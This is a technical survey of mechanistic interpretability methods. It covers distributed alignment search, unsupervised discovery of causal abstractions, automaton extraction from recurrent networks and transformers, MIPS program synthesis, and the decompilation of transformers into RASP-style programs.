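Changing z1 from 0 to 1 adds 0.94 to y1 and subtracts 0.34 from y2, whatever z2 is. Unlike the interventions described so far, this one can't be made by setting y1 and y2 to fixed values. It requires modifying their equations, a kind of intervention that Geiger and colleagues added to the theory in 2025. They prove that an invertible re-description of a model's variables loses nothing, in the sense that every intervention on the new variables has an exact counterpart on the old ones.

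Rotation is only one way to re-describe variables. In another of their examples, a single variable holding a whole number is replaced by separate variables for its digits. Setting the last digit of 47 to 2 then gives 42, with the tens digit unchanged. No rotation could separate the two digits, since they share one variable. Non-linear alignment maps could, but they are so flexible that a match is much weaker evidence.

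### Learning the rotation

In the AND network, the right angle is known in advance. For a trained network, a researcher has to find it. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the rotation by gradient descent. The researcher supplies a trained network, a program, a layer to examine and the number of dimensions to give each variable. The search then works as follows:

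1. Start with a rotation R of the layer's activations, and assign each variable its own set of rotated coordinates. Each set spans a subspace, a group of directions in the layer.
2. Draw a base input and one or more source inputs. Make the swap in the program and record the output it predicts.
3. Run the network on the same inputs and rotate the layer's activations in each run. In the base run, replace the coordinates of each swapped variable with those from its source.
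4. Rotate the result back and let the rest of the network compute its output.
5. Measure how far this output is from the program's prediction, and adjust R slightly to reduce the difference.
6. Repeat with new inputs, then report the IIA.

Steps 3 and 4 fit in one formula. If a_b and a_s are the layer's activations on the base and the source, the activations after a swap of one variable are

a′ = R⁻¹(P0·R·a_b + P1·R·a_s).

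P1 keeps the coordinates assigned to the swapped variable and sets the others to zero, and P0 does the opposite. If R does not change the activations, this is an ordinary interchange intervention on whole units.

Unlike interchange intervention training, DAS freezes the network's weights and adjusts only R, so a good result describes the original network. R must be a rotation or reflection, so it preserves the lengths of activation vectors and the angles between them. The published method can't choose the layer or the number of dimensions, so the researcher tries several.

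### The original test on hierarchical equality

The first test, from 2023, used a network with three hidden layers of 16 or 32 units, tiny by current standards. The task was hierarchical equality, with each object represented by a random list of numbers. After 1.92 million training examples, the network was correct on every test input, including inputs with objects that were not in its training data. The researchers then learned each rotation from 640,000 swaps in less than ten minutes.

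DAS was compared with two methods that use whole units. One tried blocks of neighbouring units and kept the best. The other rounded the learned rotation to the nearest assignment of single units to variables. The comparison also included two other programs that solve the task. One computes only whether the first pair matches, and the other only stores the first object, leaving all remaining work to the last step. The table gives the best IIA at the first hidden layer across the sizes and runs tried.

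| Intermediate variables in the program | DAS | Rounded to whole units | Best block of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

Useless units score about 0.5 on this task, so a search restricted to blocks of units would have found little evidence for the three-step program. With a rotation, the same program describes the layer almost perfectly. These scores come from the same swaps used to learn the rotation, but overfitting is unlikely to explain a score near 1, because a rotation of 32 units has only 496 free parameters and there were 640,000 examples.

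The perfect score came from giving each of the two variables eight dimensions in a layer of 16 units, which used the whole layer. With two dimensions per variable the score was 0.97, and with one it was 0.88, so most of the information about each relation is in a few directions. The best score for the two relations was 0.67 in the second hidden layer and 0.53 in the third, roughly as expected if the later layers combine the relations into the answer.

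Geiger and colleagues also tested whether the subspace for "the first pair matches" actually stored the identities of the two objects. They learned a second rotation inside that subspace to look for a part that stored the first object's identity. The best IIA was 0.51, so the subspace represented the relation without the objects' identities. In a language model, by contrast, a variable for the relation between two words could be split almost perfectly into the identities of the words.

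Even here, an exhaustive search over whole units would have taken about 19 years, because there are about 600 million ways to choose 16 units out of 32 and each test takes roughly one second. Gradient descent avoids testing every combination, but it searches a much larger space, which makes it easier to find a match by luck.

The researchers tested for this with untrained networks that had random weights and answered at chance. In small networks, DAS could not raise the IIA. The IIA rose as they made the hidden layer far larger than the 16 input numbers, even though these networks had not learned the task. They took the result as a sign that DAS can't create new behaviour from random structure, but it seems to me to support that conclusion only when the hidden layer is small.

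### Finding a program without guessing one

DAS can only test a program that someone has already thought of. Such a program is easy to come up with for hierarchical equality, but nobody can write down a likely algorithm for a network that predicts how proteins fold. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, June 2026) proposes a way to learn the high-level variables from the network's activations alone.

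Their method assumes that units influence each other through a small number of hidden factors. Each factor summarizes some units, and its value drives others. If 100 units influence the same 100 later units, a complete diagram has 10,000 connections, but a diagram with one factor in between has only 200. Let A be a table with a 1 wherever one unit influences another. The method assumes that A has low Boolean rank, which means that two much narrower tables can reproduce it. One lists which units feed each factor, and the other lists which units each factor drives.

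Saulus and colleagues prove that if a system has this structure, the model over the factors alone is an abstraction of the model over the units. The groups may overlap, since one unit can feed several factors. As with rotations, setting a unit to a constant corresponds to changing an equation in the high-level model. For example, suppose a factor Z3 depends on one unit driven by Z1 and another driven by Z2. Fixing the first unit removes Z1's influence on Z3 through that unit but leaves Z2's influence in place.

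This proof takes the factors as given. Finding them requires a further assumption, because one could often split a factor in two without changing anything observable. The researchers assume that every factor has anchors: at least one unit that feeds only that factor, and at least one unit that only that factor drives. A small example shows why this is enough:

| Unit | Factors it feeds | Units it influences |
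|---|---|---|
| X1 | Z1 | X5, X6 |
| X2 | Z2 | X6, X7 |
| X3 | Z1 and Z2 | X5, X6, X7 |

Only the last column is observable. The lists for X1 and X2 contain no shorter list, while the list for X3 contains both of them. So X1 and X2 must be the anchors, and their lists show exactly which units each factor drives. Saulus and colleagues prove that, with anchors, the diagram of factors is unique except for the order in which the factors are numbered.

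The values of the factors are harder to determine, because any invertible relabelling of a factor's values leaves the units' behaviour unchanged as long as the later equations undo it. If every factor is a weighted sum of units plus a constant, the only relabelling still possible is a change of scale and a shift, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

Learning the diagram from data also requires every statistical independence between units to reflect a missing connection. This condition is hard to satisfy in a neural network because if a2 is an exact function of a1, a2 adds no information once a1 is known, even about units that a2 feeds directly.

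The method trains a model to predict each unit from the factors that drive it. The training enforces anchors, limits the number of connections and forbids loops. In simulations with 16 to 128 variables and 3 to 8 factors, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones when at least one set of equations was linear. In the six settings for which the researchers list both scores, the learned factors scored between 0.73 and 0.93, while randomly rotating the true factors, which preserves their information, gave 0.64 to 0.70. The method therefore recovers more than the right subspace, though only slightly more in some settings. When all the equations were non-linear, the correlation fell to 0.63.

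The researchers also tried a real task, deciding whether a number below one million is divisible by 6, which a person would do by checking divisibility by 2 and by 3. They trained five networks, each with three hidden layers of 32 units, and set the method to find three factors. On a measure that also detects non-linear relationships, the factors matched the expected concepts with an average score of 0.72, against 0.07 for irrelevant ones such as divisibility by 7. One factor had an ordinary correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. The match with divisibility by 3 was much weaker, at 0.32 on the non-linear measure.

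The low figure has at least two possible explanations. The method may have missed a variable that the networks use, or the networks may solve the task in some other way, perhaps with a shortcut that works only up to a million. When researchers start with a guessed program, a low IIA is at least evidence against a specific claim about a specific location. With an unlabelled factor, there is no such claim to test until someone proposes what the factor means, so researchers still have to guess, but later in the process.

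The evidence is also correlational. It shows that a factor carries information about divisibility by 2, but not that the network uses the factor to reach its answer. Saulus and colleagues leave it to future work to steer a network through its discovered factors. The method also requires researchers to set the number of factors in advance, and its results varied considerably between examples and training settings. For now, the factors are best treated as candidate variables for a program, which researchers can test with swaps like any other candidates.

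## What is lost when continuous activations are reduced to a few values?

After a researcher finds the right group of units or the right rotation, the resulting variable still has a continuum of values, while most programs need only a few, such as True and False or the digits 0 to 9. The researcher therefore has to decide which values to treat as the same. Philosophers call a cause proportional if it is neither too specific nor too general for its effect. In Yablo's example, a pigeon pecks at anything red. "Crimson" is too specific a cause of a peck, and "coloured" is too general, because the pigeon ignores green targets. *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, a post on a philosophy blog, links proportionality to how fully a causal claim represents the dependencies that matter for the effect.

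Two values of a group of units in a network can be merged without loss if setting the group to either value leads to the same later behaviour, for every input and under every other intervention the researcher wants to consider. Merging fewer values than this condition allows keeps needless detail, and merging more produces false predictions. The set of interventions matters because some failures appear only under certain interventions, as when the one-bit program for the larger of two numbers failed only under swaps.

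### Keeping track of odd and even

Researchers have studied such merges most in recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and carry forward a list of activations, the hidden state:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t), y_t = g(h_t).

Here x_t is the current symbol, y_t is the output, and the hidden state h_t holds everything the network retains about earlier symbols. Replacing the hidden state with one from another string therefore has the same effect as replacing the beginning of the string. This makes recurrent networks easy to test, since ordinary runs already amount to interchange interventions on the whole hidden state. Two hidden states can be treated as the same state if every continuation of the string produces the same outputs from both.

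If a few values are enough to describe the activations, the network behaves like a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states, a rule for the next state after each symbol, and an output for each state. The standard example is parity, the task of reporting whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Two states, "even" and "odd", are enough, because a 1 switches between them and a 0 changes nothing.

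Suppose a network does this with one hidden unit that starts at 0:

h_t = h_{t−1} + x_t − 1.9·ReLU(h_{t−1} + x_t − 1).

The network outputs "odd" if h_t is above 0.5. If the weight were 2 instead of 1.9, each input of 1 would turn h into 1 − h, and the unit would alternate between 0 and 1 forever. With 1.9, each input of 1 turns h into 1 − 0.9h, and the two values slowly converge.

| Ones so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
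|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.181 | 0.499 | 0.551 | 0.504 |
| Answer | even | odd | even | odd | even | even | odd | odd |

The two-state automaton describes this network perfectly on strings with up to 29 ones. From 30 ones on, the network always answers "odd", so the automaton, which still computes parity correctly, mispredicts the network whenever the number of ones is even. Under the merge condition, the hidden states 0 and 0.1 can both be called "even" as long as no continuation contains more than 27 ones, because a continuation with 28 ones leads from 0 to "even" and from 0.1 to "odd".

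### Reading an automaton off the hidden states

The simplest way to extract an automaton is to run the network on many strings, group similar hidden states into clusters, and record which cluster each one leads to on each symbol. If two states in a cluster lead to different clusters on the same symbol, or produce different outputs, the cluster is too coarse and has to be split.

*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) describes a recent version of this reduction. The procedure links all hidden states within a distance ε of each other and treats each connected set as one state. It then merges states until no symbol leads from one state to two different states. If the merging produces a contradiction, the procedure halves ε and starts again. The resulting machine reproduces all the recorded runs but leaves transitions that never occurred in them undefined.

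Training itself sometimes merges many of a network's hidden states. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained a recurrent network with 100 units on every parity string of up to ten symbols and extracted an automaton after each pass through the data. At first the automaton grew into a tree with a separate branch for each string, so the network had memorized the answers. Then states merged until the automaton was finite, and the network became accurate on strings of up to 10,000 symbols. All 103,460 pairs of hidden states that merged matched on every later output, as a lossless merge requires.

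The proposed explanation is that the network's output varies continuously with its hidden state. If two strings need the same output and only one gets it, moving the other string's hidden state towards the correct one's also corrects its output. Hidden states merge in this way only with enough training data and small initial weights. Otherwise, the network still fits the training strings but performs at chance on longer ones, and it contains no two-state machine. Even the successful network had many more than two states, because some equivalent pairs never merged. A standard procedure for removing redundant states reduced its automaton to the two-state parity machine.

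### Queries and counterexamples

Clustering methods that fix their clusters in advance have no way of noticing that one is too coarse. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, start with a single cluster and split it only when the network's behaviour requires it. They use L\*, a classic algorithm that learns an automaton by asking how particular strings should be classified and whether a proposed automaton is correct. The network can answer the first kind of question directly. The second is the hard part, and the method approximates an answer:

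1. L\* has the network classify a series of strings as accepted or rejected, and proposes the smallest automaton that fits the results.
2. Separately, the method divides the space of hidden states into regions, beginning with one region that covers everything. The regions form a second automaton, with transitions sampled from the network.
3. The method explores the two automata in parallel, from short strings to longer ones. If the network and the proposal classify a string differently, that string is a counterexample, and L\* revises the proposal.
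4. Two strings may land in the same region but in different states of the proposal. Some continuation must then separate those two states, because the proposal has no redundant states. The method appends this continuation to both strings and runs the network. If the network disagrees with the proposal on either, L\* gets a counterexample. If not, the network really does treat the two strings differently, and the method splits the region.
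5. The search ends when the two automata agree or time runs out.

When the two-state machine is proposed for the drifting parity network, the empty string and the string "1" share the only region but belong to different states of the machine. The network also classifies them differently, so the method splits the region at 0.5, halfway between their hidden states. The automaton defined by the regions then agrees with the proposed machine, and the search stops without having explored any string longer than two symbols, far short of 30 ones. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between the two automata does not guarantee that either matches the network.

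The method worked very well on networks that had learned a simple language. It recovered the correct automaton for all seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small test languages, in under two seconds each. The researchers also trained 54 networks on randomly generated automata, and in 36 cases the method recovered exactly the language the network was meant to learn. An older approach splits every unit's range into two intervals, which gives 2⁵⁰ possible cells for a 50-unit network. On the same networks, it often produced automata with more than 60,000 states without finishing within 1,000 seconds.

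Balanced parentheses are harder, since each level of nesting needs its own state and no finite automaton can handle unlimited depth. Each counterexample added one more level to the proposed automaton. The final automata handled eight levels and agreed with their networks on 99.98% of the training strings. When the researchers looked for counterexamples by random sampling instead, the automata handled only two or three levels.

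The search also exposed errors that ordinary testing had missed. One network, trained to recognize simple email addresses, scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The method did not find a good automaton for this network, though. A proposed automaton with 134 states was hardly better than chance on the training strings, and the next revision ran out of time. L\* does not tolerate noise, so it tries to reproduce every irregular answer as a rule. A very large automaton is therefore often a sign that the network has not learned the simple language it appears to recognize.

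### Automata from transformers

Each position in a transformer can attend to all the earlier symbols, so no single hidden state carries the past forward. Replacing the activations at one position is therefore not equivalent to changing the beginning of the string, and ordinary runs can't be used in place of experiments that swap activations.

In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) adapted the method of Weiss and colleagues by treating the activations just before the output as the state. They trained small one-layer transformers on strings of 32 symbols from seven languages and tested them on strings of 100. For five of the languages, the extracted machine matched the target exactly in all three training runs.

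The parity results show that extraction can return the correct machine for a task even when the network has not learned that task for long strings. In two of the three runs, the method returned the correct two-state machine within a quarter of a second, but the transformers made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average. Over the last ten positions of the long strings, the extracted machines matched the transformers 49.6% of the time, no better than guessing. The extraction had stopped before it reached the strings on which the network and the machine differ, as in the one-unit example above.

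Extraction was more informative when the researchers trained only on valid strings. The language "Ones" contains only strings without zeros, so a correct machine needs a state for strings that already contain a zero and can never become valid. The transformers' training data included no such strings. Their accuracy over the last ten positions was 0%, while the extracted machines, which lacked this state, matched them 100% of the time. The machines were good explanations because they described the networks accurately, even though they misdescribed the language.

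Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, train a recurrent network to imitate the transformer and extract the automaton from the recurrent network. Adriaensen and Maene object that the states then belong to the recurrent network, not the transformer. The states are easier to find when a model writes out intermediate steps, because it puts each state into the text before computing the next. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) sorts the late-layer neurons of such models into automaton states and reports scores of nearly 100% on two measures, compression and distinction.

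For some tasks, continuous activations cannot be reduced to a few values without losing information the task requires. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on symbols from a random process with four hidden states. The symbols give only uncertain evidence of the current state, so an ideal predictor keeps a probability for each of the four. If state 1 has a probability of 0.9 at one position and 0.5 at another, the ideal predictions differ, but labeling both positions "state 1" discards that difference.

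X grouped the activations at one layer into four clusters and measured how far the transitions between clusters were from the true ones, where zero is a perfect match. For comparison, X did the same with an untrained transformer and with shuffled cluster labels. The last column shows the result of a swap test, which measured how much more the output changed when an activation was replaced with one from a different cluster than with one from the same cluster.

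| How clearly the symbols reveal the state | Trained | Untrained | Shuffled labels | Extra change from another cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 | 0.227 |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 | 0.072 |
| Barely | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 | 0.002 |

In the first row, the trained network's clusters do much better than shuffled labels, but an untrained network's clusters do about as well. Plausible transitions are therefore no evidence that training created the states, since much of the structure is already visible in the recent symbols. The swaps do show that the clusters affect the trained network's output in the first two rows, but even there the four values are only a rough summary of the activations. In the easiest case, when X replaced an activation with a cluster's average, the distance between the network's prediction and the correct prediction for that cluster's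 state fell from 0.785 only to 0.323, not to zero.

### From states to formulas

An automaton can be lossless and still unreadable. One that adds the last five digits of a sequence needs a separate state for each combination of digits, or 100,000 in all, whereas a program can store five numbers and add them. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, introduced MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis) to find such programs automatically:

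1. Search for the smallest recurrent network that solves the task with 100% test accuracy.
2. Rewrite its weights in a simpler form. Most of the rewrites only re-describe the hidden state, so they leave the outputs unchanged. A final step rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. Cluster the hidden states and translate each cluster into a list of bits or whole numbers. This turns the network into lookup tables.
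4. Search for the shortest formulas that reproduce the tables, and insert them into a Python program.

The third step relies on regular spacing. Suppose a hidden unit takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. All the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the values can be written as 1.5·k + 0.2, with k equal to 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the program then uses k. With several dimensions, MIPS looks for a grid that may be stretched or slanted. Clusters that represent bits need not lie on a grid, so MIPS tries every way of assigning bit patterns to them and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. There are 24 possible assignments for two bits and 40,320 for three.

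For binary addition, the hidden states formed four clusters, which MIPS translated into two bits. In its formulas, one bit is the current digit of the sum and the other is the carry. Each step adds the old carry and the two input digits. The new digit is 1 if an odd number of these three are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two are. This is the method children learn for adding long numbers, and nobody had supplied it. The researchers also proved that the program adds binary numbers of any length correctly, but the proof does not cover the original network.

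The second step can determine whether the extracted program is readable. When the task was to sum the last five numbers, the program extracted without this step contained constants such as 483 and −187, while the one extracted with it stored the last five numbers and added them.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. The researchers had excluded every task that their networks could not learn perfectly, so all 30 failures came from the extraction. Thirteen of the successes are running totals, sums of recent numbers or copies of a single number in the sequence, which suit a grid of whole numbers. On other tasks, MIPS soon failed as the number of values grew. It solved addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7, and running totals modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8.

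Michaud and colleagues identify two main causes. In some networks, noise and curvature blurred the grid, so the lookup table had a few wrong entries and no simple formula fitted it. Other networks used continuous quantities, for example to find which number had occurred most often so far, and the method had assumed that there were none. *Weights to Code* (2026) notes that the same assumption prevents MIPS from being applied directly to floating-point data. (GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model when the experiments took place in early 2024, solved 30 of the tasks from examples, and MIPS solved 13 that it did not.)

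### Features that are only on or off

The same trade-off appears in language models. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, each scaled by its strength. Many features have a clear meaning only when they are strong. In one small model, a feature was strongly active on documentation in Python code and weakly active on all sorts of text.

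In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) tried to remove the unclear part by forcing every activation strength to be 0 or 1, both in autoencoders and in related tools that predict a layer's output from its input. The average feature became easier to describe, but the language model's predictions got worse when the binary version was inserted into it. The gain in clarity also disappeared when the researchers weighted features by how often each was active. Some binary features were active on more than half of all tokens and had no discernible meaning, while no continuous feature was active on more than a tenth. Quirke and colleagues suspect that these binary features hold the information once stored in weak activations.

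*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) reports more encouraging results for a differently trained binary autoencoder, which reconstructs activations about as accurately as the methods it was compared with and has no very frequent features. This shows that how much is lost depends on the training method. But accurate reconstruction is weaker evidence that little is lost than unchanged predictions would be, because later layers may depend on the small differences that the reconstruction misses.

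### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Merging different activation values can appear lossless only because the model's output on the test inputs doesn't depend on the difference between them. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* by comparing simplified transformers with the originals on both familiar and new kinds of input.

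Their main task was to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten levels deep. The two-layer transformers were nearly perfect on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets did not appear in training, and about 75% accurate on strings with deeper nesting. The second layer finds the bracket to close by comparing a list of numbers for the current position (the query) with one for each earlier position (the keys). The researchers simplified this step in three ways:

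- Dimension reduction keeps only the few directions along which the queries and keys vary most.
- Clustering replaces each query and key with the centre of its cluster.
- One-hot attention makes each position look only at the single best match, where the original spreads its attention over several.

The simplified models used directions and clusters fitted to 1,000 training strings. A model that kept only four of the 32 dimensions almost always made the same prediction as the original on familiar bracket patterns. The two diverged considerably on unfamiliar patterns, although the original still answered almost perfectly. Clustering the activations led to the same divergence. Someone who studied only the simplified models would have concluded that the transformer generalizes worse than it does.

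One-hot attention matched the original on familiar and unfamiliar patterns but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting. In the one-unit parity network, the two-state automaton was also more reliable than the network it described. Because a discrete program cannot drift, it may hide the failures that a safety researcher is looking for.

One of the strongest patterns in the queries and keys is whether the nesting depth is odd or even. The simplified models kept this pattern, and when they attended to the wrong bracket, it was usually an even number of positions away from the right one. These errors suggest that simplification removed finer differences between depths. Those differences account for less of the variation, so dimension reduction discards them first, even though the network relies on them for unfamiliar strings.

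Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code. When they simplified one attention head at a time, the simplified model agreed with the original consistently more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Deeper nesting in Java made no visible difference. The gap was largest for closing brackets and for words that had appeared earlier. In the worst case, simplifying a head that appeared to perform induction, the copying of earlier sequences, reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and 61% in an unfamiliar language.

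One remedy is to include shifted inputs when fitting and testing the simplification. Friedman and colleagues expect this to help in some cases, for example if the clusters were also fitted to deeply nested strings. It would not help with a feature that varies little even in the new data, because dimension reduction would still drop it. Shifted inputs widen the range over which a researcher has checked the merge, but passing one shifted test does not predict the result of another. One-hot attention matched the original model on unfamiliar patterns but not on deeper nesting.

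Test inputs from outside the original distribution are more useful when researchers choose them based on the explanation. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes a circuit that decides whether a Python list is nested. One unit responds to opening brackets, and an attention head averages its activation over all the text so far. The average is higher in a nested list, and a later head compares it with a threshold. In a long nested list, the average should fall below the threshold, and the model should treat the list as flat. In tests, the model did fail on long lists, as did ordinary transformers of similar ability. The researchers could predict this only because their explanation kept the size of the activation. If they had reduced it to "nested" or "not nested", the resulting program would have closed lists of any length correctly.

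## Can a trained transformer be turned into a readable program?

Finite automata suit recurrent networks, but describing a transformer as a program requires a language with operations like attention. In *Thinking Like Transformers*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) designed one called RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language).

### A language for attention

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, at every position, and each layer adds its results to that list. An attention head scores how well a query from the current position matches a key from each available position, and turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. It then adds a weighted average of the information at those positions to the current position's list. After the heads, a feed-forward block transforms the list at each position separately.

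RASP has operations that correspond to steps in a transformer. "Select" tests every pair of positions against a rule to mark which positions each position should read from. "Aggregate" averages the values at the marked positions. Elementwise operations, like a feed-forward block, change the value at each position without using any other position.

For example, to reverse "hey", select marks for each position the position equally far from the other end, and aggregate copies the letter there. If select instead marks for each position that position and all earlier ones, aggregate turns 10, 20, 30 into the running averages 10, 15, 20. RASP can also count the marked positions, so marking for each position all positions with the same letter turns "hello" into 1, 1, 2, 2, 1.

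RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Weiss and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on a double counting task, both to give correct answers and to reproduce their program's attention patterns. It reached 99.9% accuracy with patterns close to the program's. A transformer can therefore learn such a program when it is trained on the intermediate steps, but this experiment doesn't establish what it learns without them.

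### Compiling a program into weights

The easier direction is from program to network. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph of operations.
2. Work out which values each intermediate result can take.
3. Translate each elementwise operation into a feed-forward block, and each pair of select and aggregate into an attention head.
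4. Assign these parts to layers, so that each result is ready before another part needs it.
5. Give every variable its own section of the residual stream and assemble the model.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

One of their programs computes the share of characters so far that are "x", which is also the task of the compiled transformer described earlier. Its residual stream holds 14 numbers per position, 12 of which encode the input. The other two hold the program's variables, which are whether the current character is "x" and the share of "x" so far.

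Compiled networks are useful for testing interpretability methods because the right explanation is known. But they are far tidier than trained networks, so a method that recovers programs from them may fail on trained ones. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) similarly attributes the readability of Tracr's weights to the compiler, not to training. Software agents can now write weights too, as in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026).

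### Transformers trained to be programs

A compromise is to train a transformer under restrictions that guarantee a readable result. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) gives each variable its own section of the residual stream, as Tracr does. In the basic version, each attention head must choose one variable for its queries, one for its keys and one for the values it copies. The head also learns a rule that pairs each query value with exactly one key value, and copies from the nearest matching position.

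Gradient descent cannot adjust all-or-nothing choices, so training starts with mixtures of the options and gradually shifts each mixture toward a single option. After training, a converter keeps the most probable option for each choice and writes the network as a Python program that computes the same function. *Weights to Code* extracts programs from another restricted architecture, the Discrete Transformer. Restricting only the general structure would not be enough. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* that even when an architecture's structure matches an algorithm, ordinary training can produce weights that bear no clear relation to that algorithm.

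The sharpening can destroy what the network has learned. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) found that a partly trained addition network got 90.5% of complete answers right while its choices were still mixtures, but the program extracted from it got 14.2% right.

Readable code can also remain hard to understand. In one task, the program has to list the distinct numbers in a sequence from most to least frequent. For 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4 the answer is 4, 3, 1, but the program returned 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the second position and found a line that correctly counted four 4s. The last step multiplies this count by learned weights and adds the result to each answer's score:

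| Contribution at the second position | Score for 3 | Score for 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything else | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| The count of 4s | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

The program describes the network exactly, and every line is easy to read, but its last step still consists of unexplained weights. A reader can't tell from the code, for example, why a count of four should lower the score for 3 by 8.584.

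Having the code did help find a different kind of error. Another program labels each number in a sequence with how often it occurs, and it was right on every sampled test sequence. Given seven copies of 4, it counted seven but output six, because no training example had seven as an answer and so the program had no label for it. The researchers then tested a second network of the same design on all 335,922 sequences of one to seven numbers drawn from a set of six. It failed on 42 of them, and a random sample of 1,000 from the full set would miss all 42 about 88% of the time. After the researchers added examples with larger counts and retrained, five networks labeled every sequence correctly.

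### Rewriting an ordinary transformer exactly

Most transformers are trained without such restrictions. A possible shortcut is to have a language model read the weights. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 relied on local arithmetic and familiar datasets when it read small image networks, and showed no sign of tracing the computation between input and output.

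*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from an exact rewriting of the transformer. Its dialect, D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), replaces the yes-or-no marks of select with numerical scores, so that aggregate can compute the same weighted averages as an attention head. Another operation, project, turns a variable into scores for the possible next symbols. The method applies to networks built like GPT-2 and has four steps.

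The first step removes an obstacle called layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream before each head and block. It subtracts the mean of the list x and divides by its spread:

(x − mean(x)) / √(variance(x) + ε) · γ + β.

Here γ and β are learned weights, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Since the spread depends on the whole list at once, the effect of a sum cannot be split into the effects of its parts. Huang and colleagues replace the division with multiplication by a fixed, learned γ′:

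(x − mean(x)) · γ′ + β.

This approximation is the method's main assumption. If it changes the network's behaviour too much, decompilation fails.

The second step splits the residual stream into its sources. At the input, the list at position i is E·tᵢ + P·pᵢ, where tᵢ marks which symbol is there, pᵢ marks which position it is, and the matrices E and P hold the network's learned encodings. If M is the matrix that a head uses to compare queries with keys, its score for reading from position s is

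(E·tᵢ + P·pᵢ)ᵀ · M · (E·tₛ + P·pₛ).

Multiplying this out gives four terms, one for each pairing of the symbol or position at i with the symbol or position at s, and each term becomes one select. The term for two symbols uses the matrix EᵀME, which has a row and a column for every symbol, so each entry shows how strongly one symbol attends to another. The entries of M itself refer to directions in the residual stream, which may have no meaning on their own.

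The head's output also splits into an average of symbols and an average of positions, and each becomes a new variable. The next layer uses these in the same way as the original two. Every variable therefore corresponds to a path, such as "the symbols, as moved by head 1 of layer 1 and then by head 3 of layer 2".

### Why the exact program is so long

A one-layer transformer with one head becomes a program of 13 lines: four selects, two aggregates, one elementwise operation, five projections and a final prediction. The number of paths grows very quickly with more layers. If v variables enter a layer with four heads, each head needs v² selects, one for each pair of variables. Each head also produces a moved copy of every variable, which makes 5v variables including the originals. The method also tries to split the feed-forward block into separate functions of one variable each, which doubles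 the number to 10v.

| Layer | Variables entering | Selects | Variables leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 1,600 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 160,000 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 16,000,000 | 20,000 |

Adding the other operations gives 56 lines for one layer and 16,201,616 for four layers. The line count does not depend on how many numbers the residual stream holds. This is an advantage over earlier translations into logic, which need a separate formula for each of those numbers.

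### Pruning the program

The third step deletes most of these lines. Each connection gets a gate, a trainable probability of being kept, and the activation that would pass through a closed gate is replaced by a constant. The constants are the loss-minimizing ones that Li and Janson proposed for ablation, except that Huang and colleagues use the same constant at every position in the text. Training minimizes

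(difference between the outputs of the network and the pruned version) + λ · (expected number of connections).

The difference is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. To learn which gates to close, the procedure often mixes the real activation with the constant in random proportions and measures how the difference changes. It learns the values of γ′ at the same time.

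Writing out 16 million lines before pruning would be impractical, so the pruning has three rounds. The first removes whole connections between heads and blocks, along with every path that uses them. The second expands the remaining connections into paths and prunes those. The third prunes pairs of variables within selects. Huang and colleagues repeat this with different values of λ, then take the shortest program that agrees with the network on at least 90% of inputs.

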